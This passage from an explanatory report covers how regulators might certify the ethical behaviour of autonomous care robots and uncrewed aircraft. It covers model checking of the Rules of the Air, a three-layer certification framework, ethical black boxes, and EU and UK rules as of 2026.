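The alternative is to let each household or community choose. Charisi and colleagues suggest that users of a care robot could set how much privacy they want, or pick from a few preset options, with the robot explaining what it would do in different situations. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) proposes a format for describing whole ethical theories, so that a care robot or digital assistant could offer a choice between them. The researchers applied four theories to each of their example cases.

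Cultural differences are a strong argument for local choice. Charisi and colleagues warn of "cultural imperialism", because behaviour that is ethical in one region may be unethical in another. A robot built in one society brings that society's ethics into the homes where it works, and may gradually change what people there consider normal. Five ethicists from similar universities could all agree and still misjudge what a family elsewhere expects when a grandparent refuses medicine.

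Local settings also have problems. Charisi and colleagues point out that many users will keep the default, which leaves the choice with the manufacturer. It may also be unclear whose settings should count. In a poll they cite, people's answers about whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink depended on who owned the robot. Settings also add to the engineers' work, because ten yes-or-no settings produce 1,024 versions of the robot. A model checker may be able to cover them all, but nobody could hold a trial with residents for each one.

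To combine the two approaches, Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot could learn its users' values, store them as explicit rules and then recheck itself against a set of standard scenarios. The robot would flag any case where a user's preferences led to a choice that conflicted with widely accepted ethics. Users could choose freely as long as the robot still met the minimum set by the standard scenarios.

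This seems the most promising arrangement, as long as the minimum covers harm to other people and the settings mostly affect the person who chooses them. Residents can reasonably decide how often the robot reminds them to drink water, but they shouldn't be able to stop it from reporting a fire in a shared building.

Some choices that affect only one person will still be difficult. Suppose a healthy resident tells the robot never to call anyone after a fall. Three years later the resident, who now has dementia, breaks a hip and tells the robot to go away. The resident has been consistent, but the family may argue that neither instruction took account of a broken hip. The people who write the standard scenarios would have to decide whether to include this one, and ethicists might well disagree about what the robot should do.

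## Certification by a regulator when no human is in control

A set of standard scenarios will protect residents only if someone can stop companies from selling robots that fail them. For aircraft and medicines, regulators do this through certification. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A certificate means that an independent body has found that a machine complies with the relevant regulations. The machine then counts in law as safe enough, with an acceptable remaining risk, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

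### Approving products and examining people

Regulators approve products and people differently. According to Charisi and colleagues, a product's certificate covers careful use within stated limits and confirms that the manufacturer has taken the steps needed to avoid or reduce foreseeable risks. A chainsaw's certificate might cover cutting wood with the guard in place, but not breaking down a door. Surgeons and drivers instead have to pass an examination, sometimes more than once in a career, to show that they have the understanding and skill the work needs. Examiners often test candidates on regulations about how they should behave.

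The chainsaw's certificate can be narrow because a person decides what to cut. The examination can be short because examiners take a lot for granted. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from aviation. Examiners assume that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, would recognise an alarming noise the first time they heard it, and wants to stay alive. Pilots are not required to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off.

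### The missing operator

Dennis and colleagues designed their uncrewed aircraft, which ranks plans by how unethical they are, partly so that a regulator could certify it. Together with Charisi and colleagues' account of licensing, their argument goes like this:

1. Society lets a dangerous machine operate only if it has good reason to expect acceptable behaviour from the machine and from whoever controls it.
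2. For an ordinary aircraft, a regulator certifies the machine and examines the pilot.
3. The regulator also makes assumptions about the pilot that nobody tests. It assumes that the pilot doesn't intend to commit murder with the aircraft, and will break the Rules of the Air if that is necessary to save a life.
4. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot, so these assumptions no longer describe anyone.
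5. If people still want aircraft to behave that way, someone has to write the behaviour down as a requirement on the machine, and the manufacturer has to show that the machine meets it.

The new requirement would supplement more familiar ones. Dennis and colleagues give as examples a technical requirement that an aircraft can fly at 10,000 feet, a legal requirement that a car has visible registration markings, and an ethical requirement that an uncrewed aircraft never chooses a dangerous action if it has another option.

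One way to avoid the last step is to keep the machine away from situations that need judgement. Many factory robots work in areas that people can't enter, and in 2011 most useful civil flights by uncrewed aircraft in the UK had to take place in airspace reserved for them. A care robot can't work this way, because its job is to be among people.

Replacing the pilot also has an advantage for the regulator. Dennis and colleagues consider untested assumptions about human pilots unavoidable, because it is extremely difficult to predict what a person will do. Engineers can inspect a machine's decision-making program, so a regulator can ask for evidence about it that no pilot could supply. The regulator may also need that evidence more. The threat of punishment helps keep people within the rules but has no effect on a machine, so any constraint on the machine has to work before it acts.

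### Obstacles to writing and checking the requirement

Regulators have no agreed set of ethical requirements to apply. Charisi and colleagues expect some requirements to come from regulators and standards bodies, others from designers who want to go further, and others from users with their own preferences. Governments have occasionally proposed basic rules. Germany's transport ministry, for example, announced a policy that cars should damage property rather than injure people and must not classify people by characteristics such as age or size. An engineer could check a car's software against both rules, but they don't settle what the car should do if every option injures someone.

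Countries also differ on when an operator may break a rule. Fisher and colleagues report that German law at the time didn't let drivers exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because speeding might endanger someone else. A car that speeds to hospital with a dying passenger would therefore fail a German regulator's test, though many people would say speeding was the right decision.

Even if everyone agreed on the text of a standard, different people would need different evidence. Charisi and colleagues distinguish designers, who need to find the remaining faults, from users, who want to know what the machine can do and whether it respects their own norms. Regulators need confidence that the machine meets the standard, and insurers need to know who is liable. A counterexample that lists 40 events in a care robot's program would be useful to its designer but would mean little to a resident's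 daughter who wants to know whether the robot will call her if her father falls.

Unforeseen situations cause a more basic problem. According to Fisher and colleagues, current approaches to certification often assume that a system faces a finite set of hazards, which engineers can fully identify beforehand and which won't change during the system's life. This is roughly true of a lift, but not of a robot that moves between homes and keeps learning. Testing can't make up for hazards that engineers haven't identified when the required failure rate is very low, as in aviation, where a catastrophic failure typically has to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours.

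Regulators also have to judge how far the evidence applies to the robot being certified. A proof is often about a model of the robot, so the manufacturer has to argue separately that the robot matches the model.

The robot and its surroundings will change after approval. Recalling every robot for each change would be expensive, and many changes are harmless. Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that the robot should check whether it is still operating within the limits of its certificate. They call this self-certification, although the robot would not renew its own certificate. It would need a model of its own parts and a safety model, which lists the assumptions behind its approval. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second now reports only 10 times, the robot could conclude that the sensor is faulty, tell its operator and rely on other sensors.

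The idea is sensible for worn parts and failing sensors, because engineers can describe how these should behave. It would be less useful for changes that matter ethically. For example, a resident's growing confusion may invalidate the assumption that "no" means no, but the robot could notice this only if the safety model included that assumption and the robot had some way to test it.

### Three Rules of the Air

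*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) tested whether model checking could supply part of the missing evidence. UK policy required uncrewed aircraft to meet at least the same safety and operational standards as crewed ones. The researchers reasoned that because a pilot must know and follow the Rules of the Air, a manufacturer could begin by proving that its software follows them too.

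The Rules run to about 15,000 words, many of them ambiguous. Some depend on ideas such as what the other pilot intends or what is likely to happen. The researchers chose three clear rules that didn't involve exact heights or distances:

| Rule | What it requires | Property that the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sense and avoid | If two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right | If an object is approaching, the aircraft's direction is right |
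| Turns near an aerodrome | All turns are to the left unless the aircraft has other instructions | If the aircraft changes heading near an aerodrome, with no other instructions and nothing approaching, its direction isn't right |
| Taxi clearance | An aircraft doesn't taxi without permission | If the aircraft is taxiing, it has clearance |

In temporal logic, the second property is:

□ ( changing_heading ∧ near_aerodrome ∧ ¬told_otherwise ∧ ¬object_approaching → ¬ direction_right )

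The quoted rule doesn't include the condition about approaching objects. Without that condition, an aircraft that met another head-on near an aerodrome might have to turn right under one rule and left under the other. The researchers gave priority to avoiding a collision. Nearly everyone would accept that choice, but it shows that someone has to interpret the rules before a computer can check them.

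The first model represented the aircraft's decision-making as a simple set of reactions. Messages about approaching objects and course changes could arrive at any time, and the model checker SPIN explored all the possibilities. The model satisfied all three properties, and each check took milliseconds. The second version of the decision-maker was a BDI agent with 44 plans, and the model checker AJPF confirmed that it satisfied the same three properties. These checks took minutes or hours, but the agent could handle more complicated decisions.

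To see whether the method would catch a realistic mistake, the researchers removed the priority between avoiding a collision and changing course. Without that priority, the aircraft began to turn right to avoid another aircraft, then turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first rule.

These are good results for a first attempt, but three rules are a small part of the document, and Webster and colleagues picked them because they were easy to formalise. The aircraft was also modelled without flight controls or physical surroundings. They present the proof as one piece of evidence for certification, to be used alongside existing methods for the airframe, sensors and control systems.

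### Following a pilot's rules and having a pilot's judgement

An autonomous aircraft could follow every rule and still lack the judgement that regulators assume a pilot has. A written examination is weaker evidence of understanding for a program than for a person. People have limited memories, so a candidate who answers a wide range of questions correctly probably understands the subject. Fisher and colleagues point out that software could store the answers without being able to apply them.

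Webster and colleagues tried to add some of the judgement that pilots call airmanship. Suppose another aircraft approaches head-on and its left wing drops, a sign that it is about to turn left. If the uncrewed aircraft turned right, as the rule requires, the two would move towards the same side and might collide. A sensible pilot would turn left instead.

The researchers gave the agent plans for this case and changed the property to match. The new property required the agent to turn left if it believed that the other aircraft intended to turn left, and right if it believed that the other intended to turn right or if it didn't know. AJPF confirmed all three cases. The improved aircraft would fail the original check, so a regulator who insisted on the literal rule would have to reject the safer design.

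The aircraft has still only acquired a longer list of rules, and it would be no better prepared for an emergency that nobody had put on the list. The agent that ranks plans by the concerns they violate is less limited, because it can compare plans that its programmers never saw. But it relies on a planner to suggest the plans and label their risks, which is a large part of a pilot's judgement.

Another reply is that examiners don't prove that a human pilot has good judgement either. They test a small sample of the pilot's behaviour and assume the rest will be as good. But a long record of human flying supports that assumption, and people share common sense that a new program may lack. A machine would have to build up its own record, perhaps under supervision.

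A regulator could relax that supervision in stages. If a program prescribes skin creams, a physician could approve every prescription at first, then check only a sample once the program had a good record. This would work because a physician would usually have time to correct a mistake, but nobody could review an aircraft's choice in the seconds before a collision.

Because of this objection, no one can claim that the verified aircraft is equivalent to a pilot. The proof still has value, because an aircraft that breaks the rules in ordinary flight would be unacceptable however well it handled emergencies.

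### A framework with three layers

Fisher and colleagues' 2020 framework separates ordinary rule-following from the judgement needed in exceptional cases. It divides an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers, which need different kinds of evidence:

| Layer | What it does | Example in aviation | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot | Mathematical proofs about the control system, simulation and testing |
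| Rules | Follows written rules in normal operation | Rules of the Air | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic searches of the code for common faults, and monitoring during operation |
| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules don't fit | Airmanship | Model checking of the agent's priorities, and scenarios that test its choices |

They suggest working out what the evidence should establish by starting with how authorities license people for the same job. If a written examination tests a pilot's knowledge, the regulator should test the software in scenarios where it has to use that knowledge, or ask for a proof that it always does. If the licence depends partly on ethical understanding, engineers can verify the software's priorities, provided it represents them explicitly.

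One example is a drone that is about to crash. Its remote operator should alert air traffic control and cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area, rather than obey the boundary and crash among people. A regulator could turn this into a scenario and require the software to make the same choice.

Regulators next have to list the qualities that examiners never test because they assume every adult has them, such as common sense and a wish to survive. Regulators also have to decide which laws the machine may break and when, and look for equipment designed on the assumption that a human will operate it, such as controls that allow for a person's reaction time. They can drop some human requirements, such as checks for an inflated ego or oversensitivity to criticism of one's flying, because these don't apply to software.

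Under the framework, regulators should also state obvious prohibitions. A human operator knows not to give radiation to a patient when no staff member has started the treatment, but a machine's specification has to include the ban. Regulators also need to specify how much work the system must do. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft. A care robot could likewise avoid bumping into anyone by never leaving its charging point, so its specification needs to include a minimum level of help.

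A regulator may need to know both what a machine did and why. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it is wrong about the speed limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. If the car's agent has explicit beliefs, the regulator can inspect them to see which explanation is right.

The least developed part of the framework is the boundary between the rules and the principles. The machine has to recognise an exceptional situation before it can decide whether to break a rule. It will follow the rules even when they lead to disaster if it recognises too few of these situations, and it will break rules it should have followed if it recognises too many. Fisher and colleagues ask how a system should identify these situations, but leave the answer to be worked out for each kind of machine.

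### Leaving the choice of method to the manufacturer

Charisi and colleagues suggest separating regulation from verification. The regulator would set a requirement, and the manufacturer could choose proof, simulation or testing to show that it meets the requirement. The manufacturer would have to state the limits of its evidence clearly. The regulator, the manufacturer or the user could then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

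No single method suits a whole robot. The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends applying the strongest methods to the most critical components. It also recommends tracing each requirement through the design and into the finished system, so that a regulator can see which evidence supports it.

The drawback is that someone has to compare very different kinds of evidence. One company may prove that a model of its robot always calls for help, and another may show that its real robot called for help in 997 of 1,000 trials. It isn't obvious which robot is safer. A specialist regulator might work it out by asking about the model and the trials, but leaving the question to a family choosing a robot would be unfair.

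Aviation already accepts formal proof as one form of evidence. Fisher and colleagues list DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main guidance on aircraft software, which covers formal methods in certification. They also note that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends formal methods for all but its lowest safety level. A regulator that wanted proofs about a robot's ethical behaviour would therefore have precedents for handling them, but it would still have to supply the ethical requirement.

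### The ethical black box

Some failures will get past any certification process, so investigators need to find out what went wrong. Charisi and colleagues support an ethical black box, which Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would store data from the period before an accident. It would also record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning.

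Suppose a care robot fails to call for help after a fall. A camera recording might show only that the robot stood still. The black box could show whether the robot never believed anyone was on the floor, believed the person had refused help, or was about to call when its battery failed. The manufacturer would have to fix a different fault in each case, and a court might blame different people.

If the robot predicts consequences by simulation, investigators could also replay its predictions and see which alternatives it considered. The humanoid robots that followed Asimov's laws already kept such a log. A recorder would reveal less about a large neural network, because the network's internal numbers don't correspond neatly to beliefs or reasons.

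Designers still have to decide what the box should record, how often, how long a period it should cover and how to protect people's privacy. Privacy is a serious problem in a home, where the evidence about a fall could include hours of private conversation. Manufacturers may also want to keep their robots' reasoning secret from lawyers and expert witnesses. Charisi and colleagues argue for industry standards, including a single compulsory standard for driverless cars, because investigators would otherwise have to decode a different system after each crash.

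### What standards and laws require in December 2026

In June 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still described the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. The main standards and laws regulate how companies design robots, how safe the robots are and who is responsible for them. They contain very little about which ethical choices a robot should make:

| Standard or law | Main subject | Is any ethical requirement precise enough to verify? |
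|---|---|---|
| BS 8611:2023 | Identifying and reducing ethical risks | No |
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Considering ethics during design | No, though a company that follows it should produce requirements of its own |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency | Yes, but only about what the system reveals |
| EU AI Act | Managing the risks of AI systems | No requirement on the robot's ethical choices |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machinery | Only safety limits, once the manufacturer has defined the robot's task |
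| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety of, and responsibility for, self-driving vehicles | No, because it sets a general standard based on human drivers |

None of the six requires or rules out formal proof. A manufacturer can include a proof in its evidence, but has no assurance that an assessor will give the proof much weight.

BS 8611 is a guide to help designers look for ethical hazards, which are possible sources of harm to psychological, social or environmental wellbeing, such as hidden bias in a robot's training data. The British Standards Institution published a new edition in 2023, but it still offers recommendations rather than requirements, so a regulator can't use it as a pass-or-fail test.

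The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has now published several standards that Fisher and colleagues listed as drafts in 2020. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for identifying people's values and considering them during design. Two companies could both follow it and still build care robots that respond differently to the same refusal from a user. IEEE 7001 is easier to check because it defines measurable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. An assessor can test whether a robot explains its last action when a user asks, but a robot could pass this test even if the decision it explained was a terrible one.

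The EU changed its plans for robots in July 2026. The AI Act contains requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that act as safety components in other products. The Act would have applied these requirements directly to machinery, the legal category that covers many robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the Act to a few provisions for machinery and tells the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. It also postpones the high-risk requirements for other products, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the current dates:

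| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses on its own list, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

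A care robot that counts as a medical device therefore remains directly under the AI Act, while one that counts only as machinery doesn't. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Under the amendment, a function that only provides convenience or assistance is not a safety function. A meal reminder probably wouldn't count as one, but a system that calls for help after a fall could well count.

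Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what the new machinery requirements must reflect: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These are mostly duties on the manufacturer, which could fulfil every one without deciding whether its robot should call for help when an injured person asks it not to.

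Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change temporarily leaves AI in machinery without equivalent rules. This is a real danger if the Commission misses its deadline, but otherwise robots will go without such rules no longer than other regulated products, whose high-risk requirements also start in August 2028.

Under the Machinery Regulation, if a machine's behaviour evolves as it learns, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. Once a manufacturer has defined both, engineers could express this limit as a formal property and try to prove it. The machine must also record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. This record resembles the ethical black box but covers only safety decisions.

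Not every product needs independent assessment either. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that if the law on a product lets a company rely on agreed standards instead of an outside assessor, the presence of high-risk AI doesn't by itself change that. The Machinery Regulation does require outside assessment for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. In *Joint Industry Position*, manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone this requirement by at least 24 months.

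Both EU laws partly avoid the problem of the missing operator by keeping a human involved. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets someone stop or restart them remotely or move them to a safe position. This works well when a robot is about to hit someone, but is much less useful when it has failed to notice a person on the floor, because stopping the robot doesn't bring help.

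The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for ensuring that a self-driving vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A person in the vehicle who could take over is called the user-in-charge. While the vehicle is driving itself, that person is generally not guilty of offences that result from how it drives, but must take control when the vehicle issues a valid request. They also keep other duties, such as having insurance. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees it.

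The Act requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A court can decide whether a particular driver met that standard, but engineers can't test a vehicle against it in a model checker until someone has turned it into accident rates, scenarios or rules of behaviour.

The Act also leaves some room for breaking a rule in an emergency. A vehicle counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so a car that crosses a solid white line to avoid a child wouldn't automatically fail this test. But the Act doesn't specify when a car should cross the line, and a manufacturer that wanted to prove that its car makes this decision correctly would have to write that requirement itself. In June 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full Act into effect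 in the second half of 2027.
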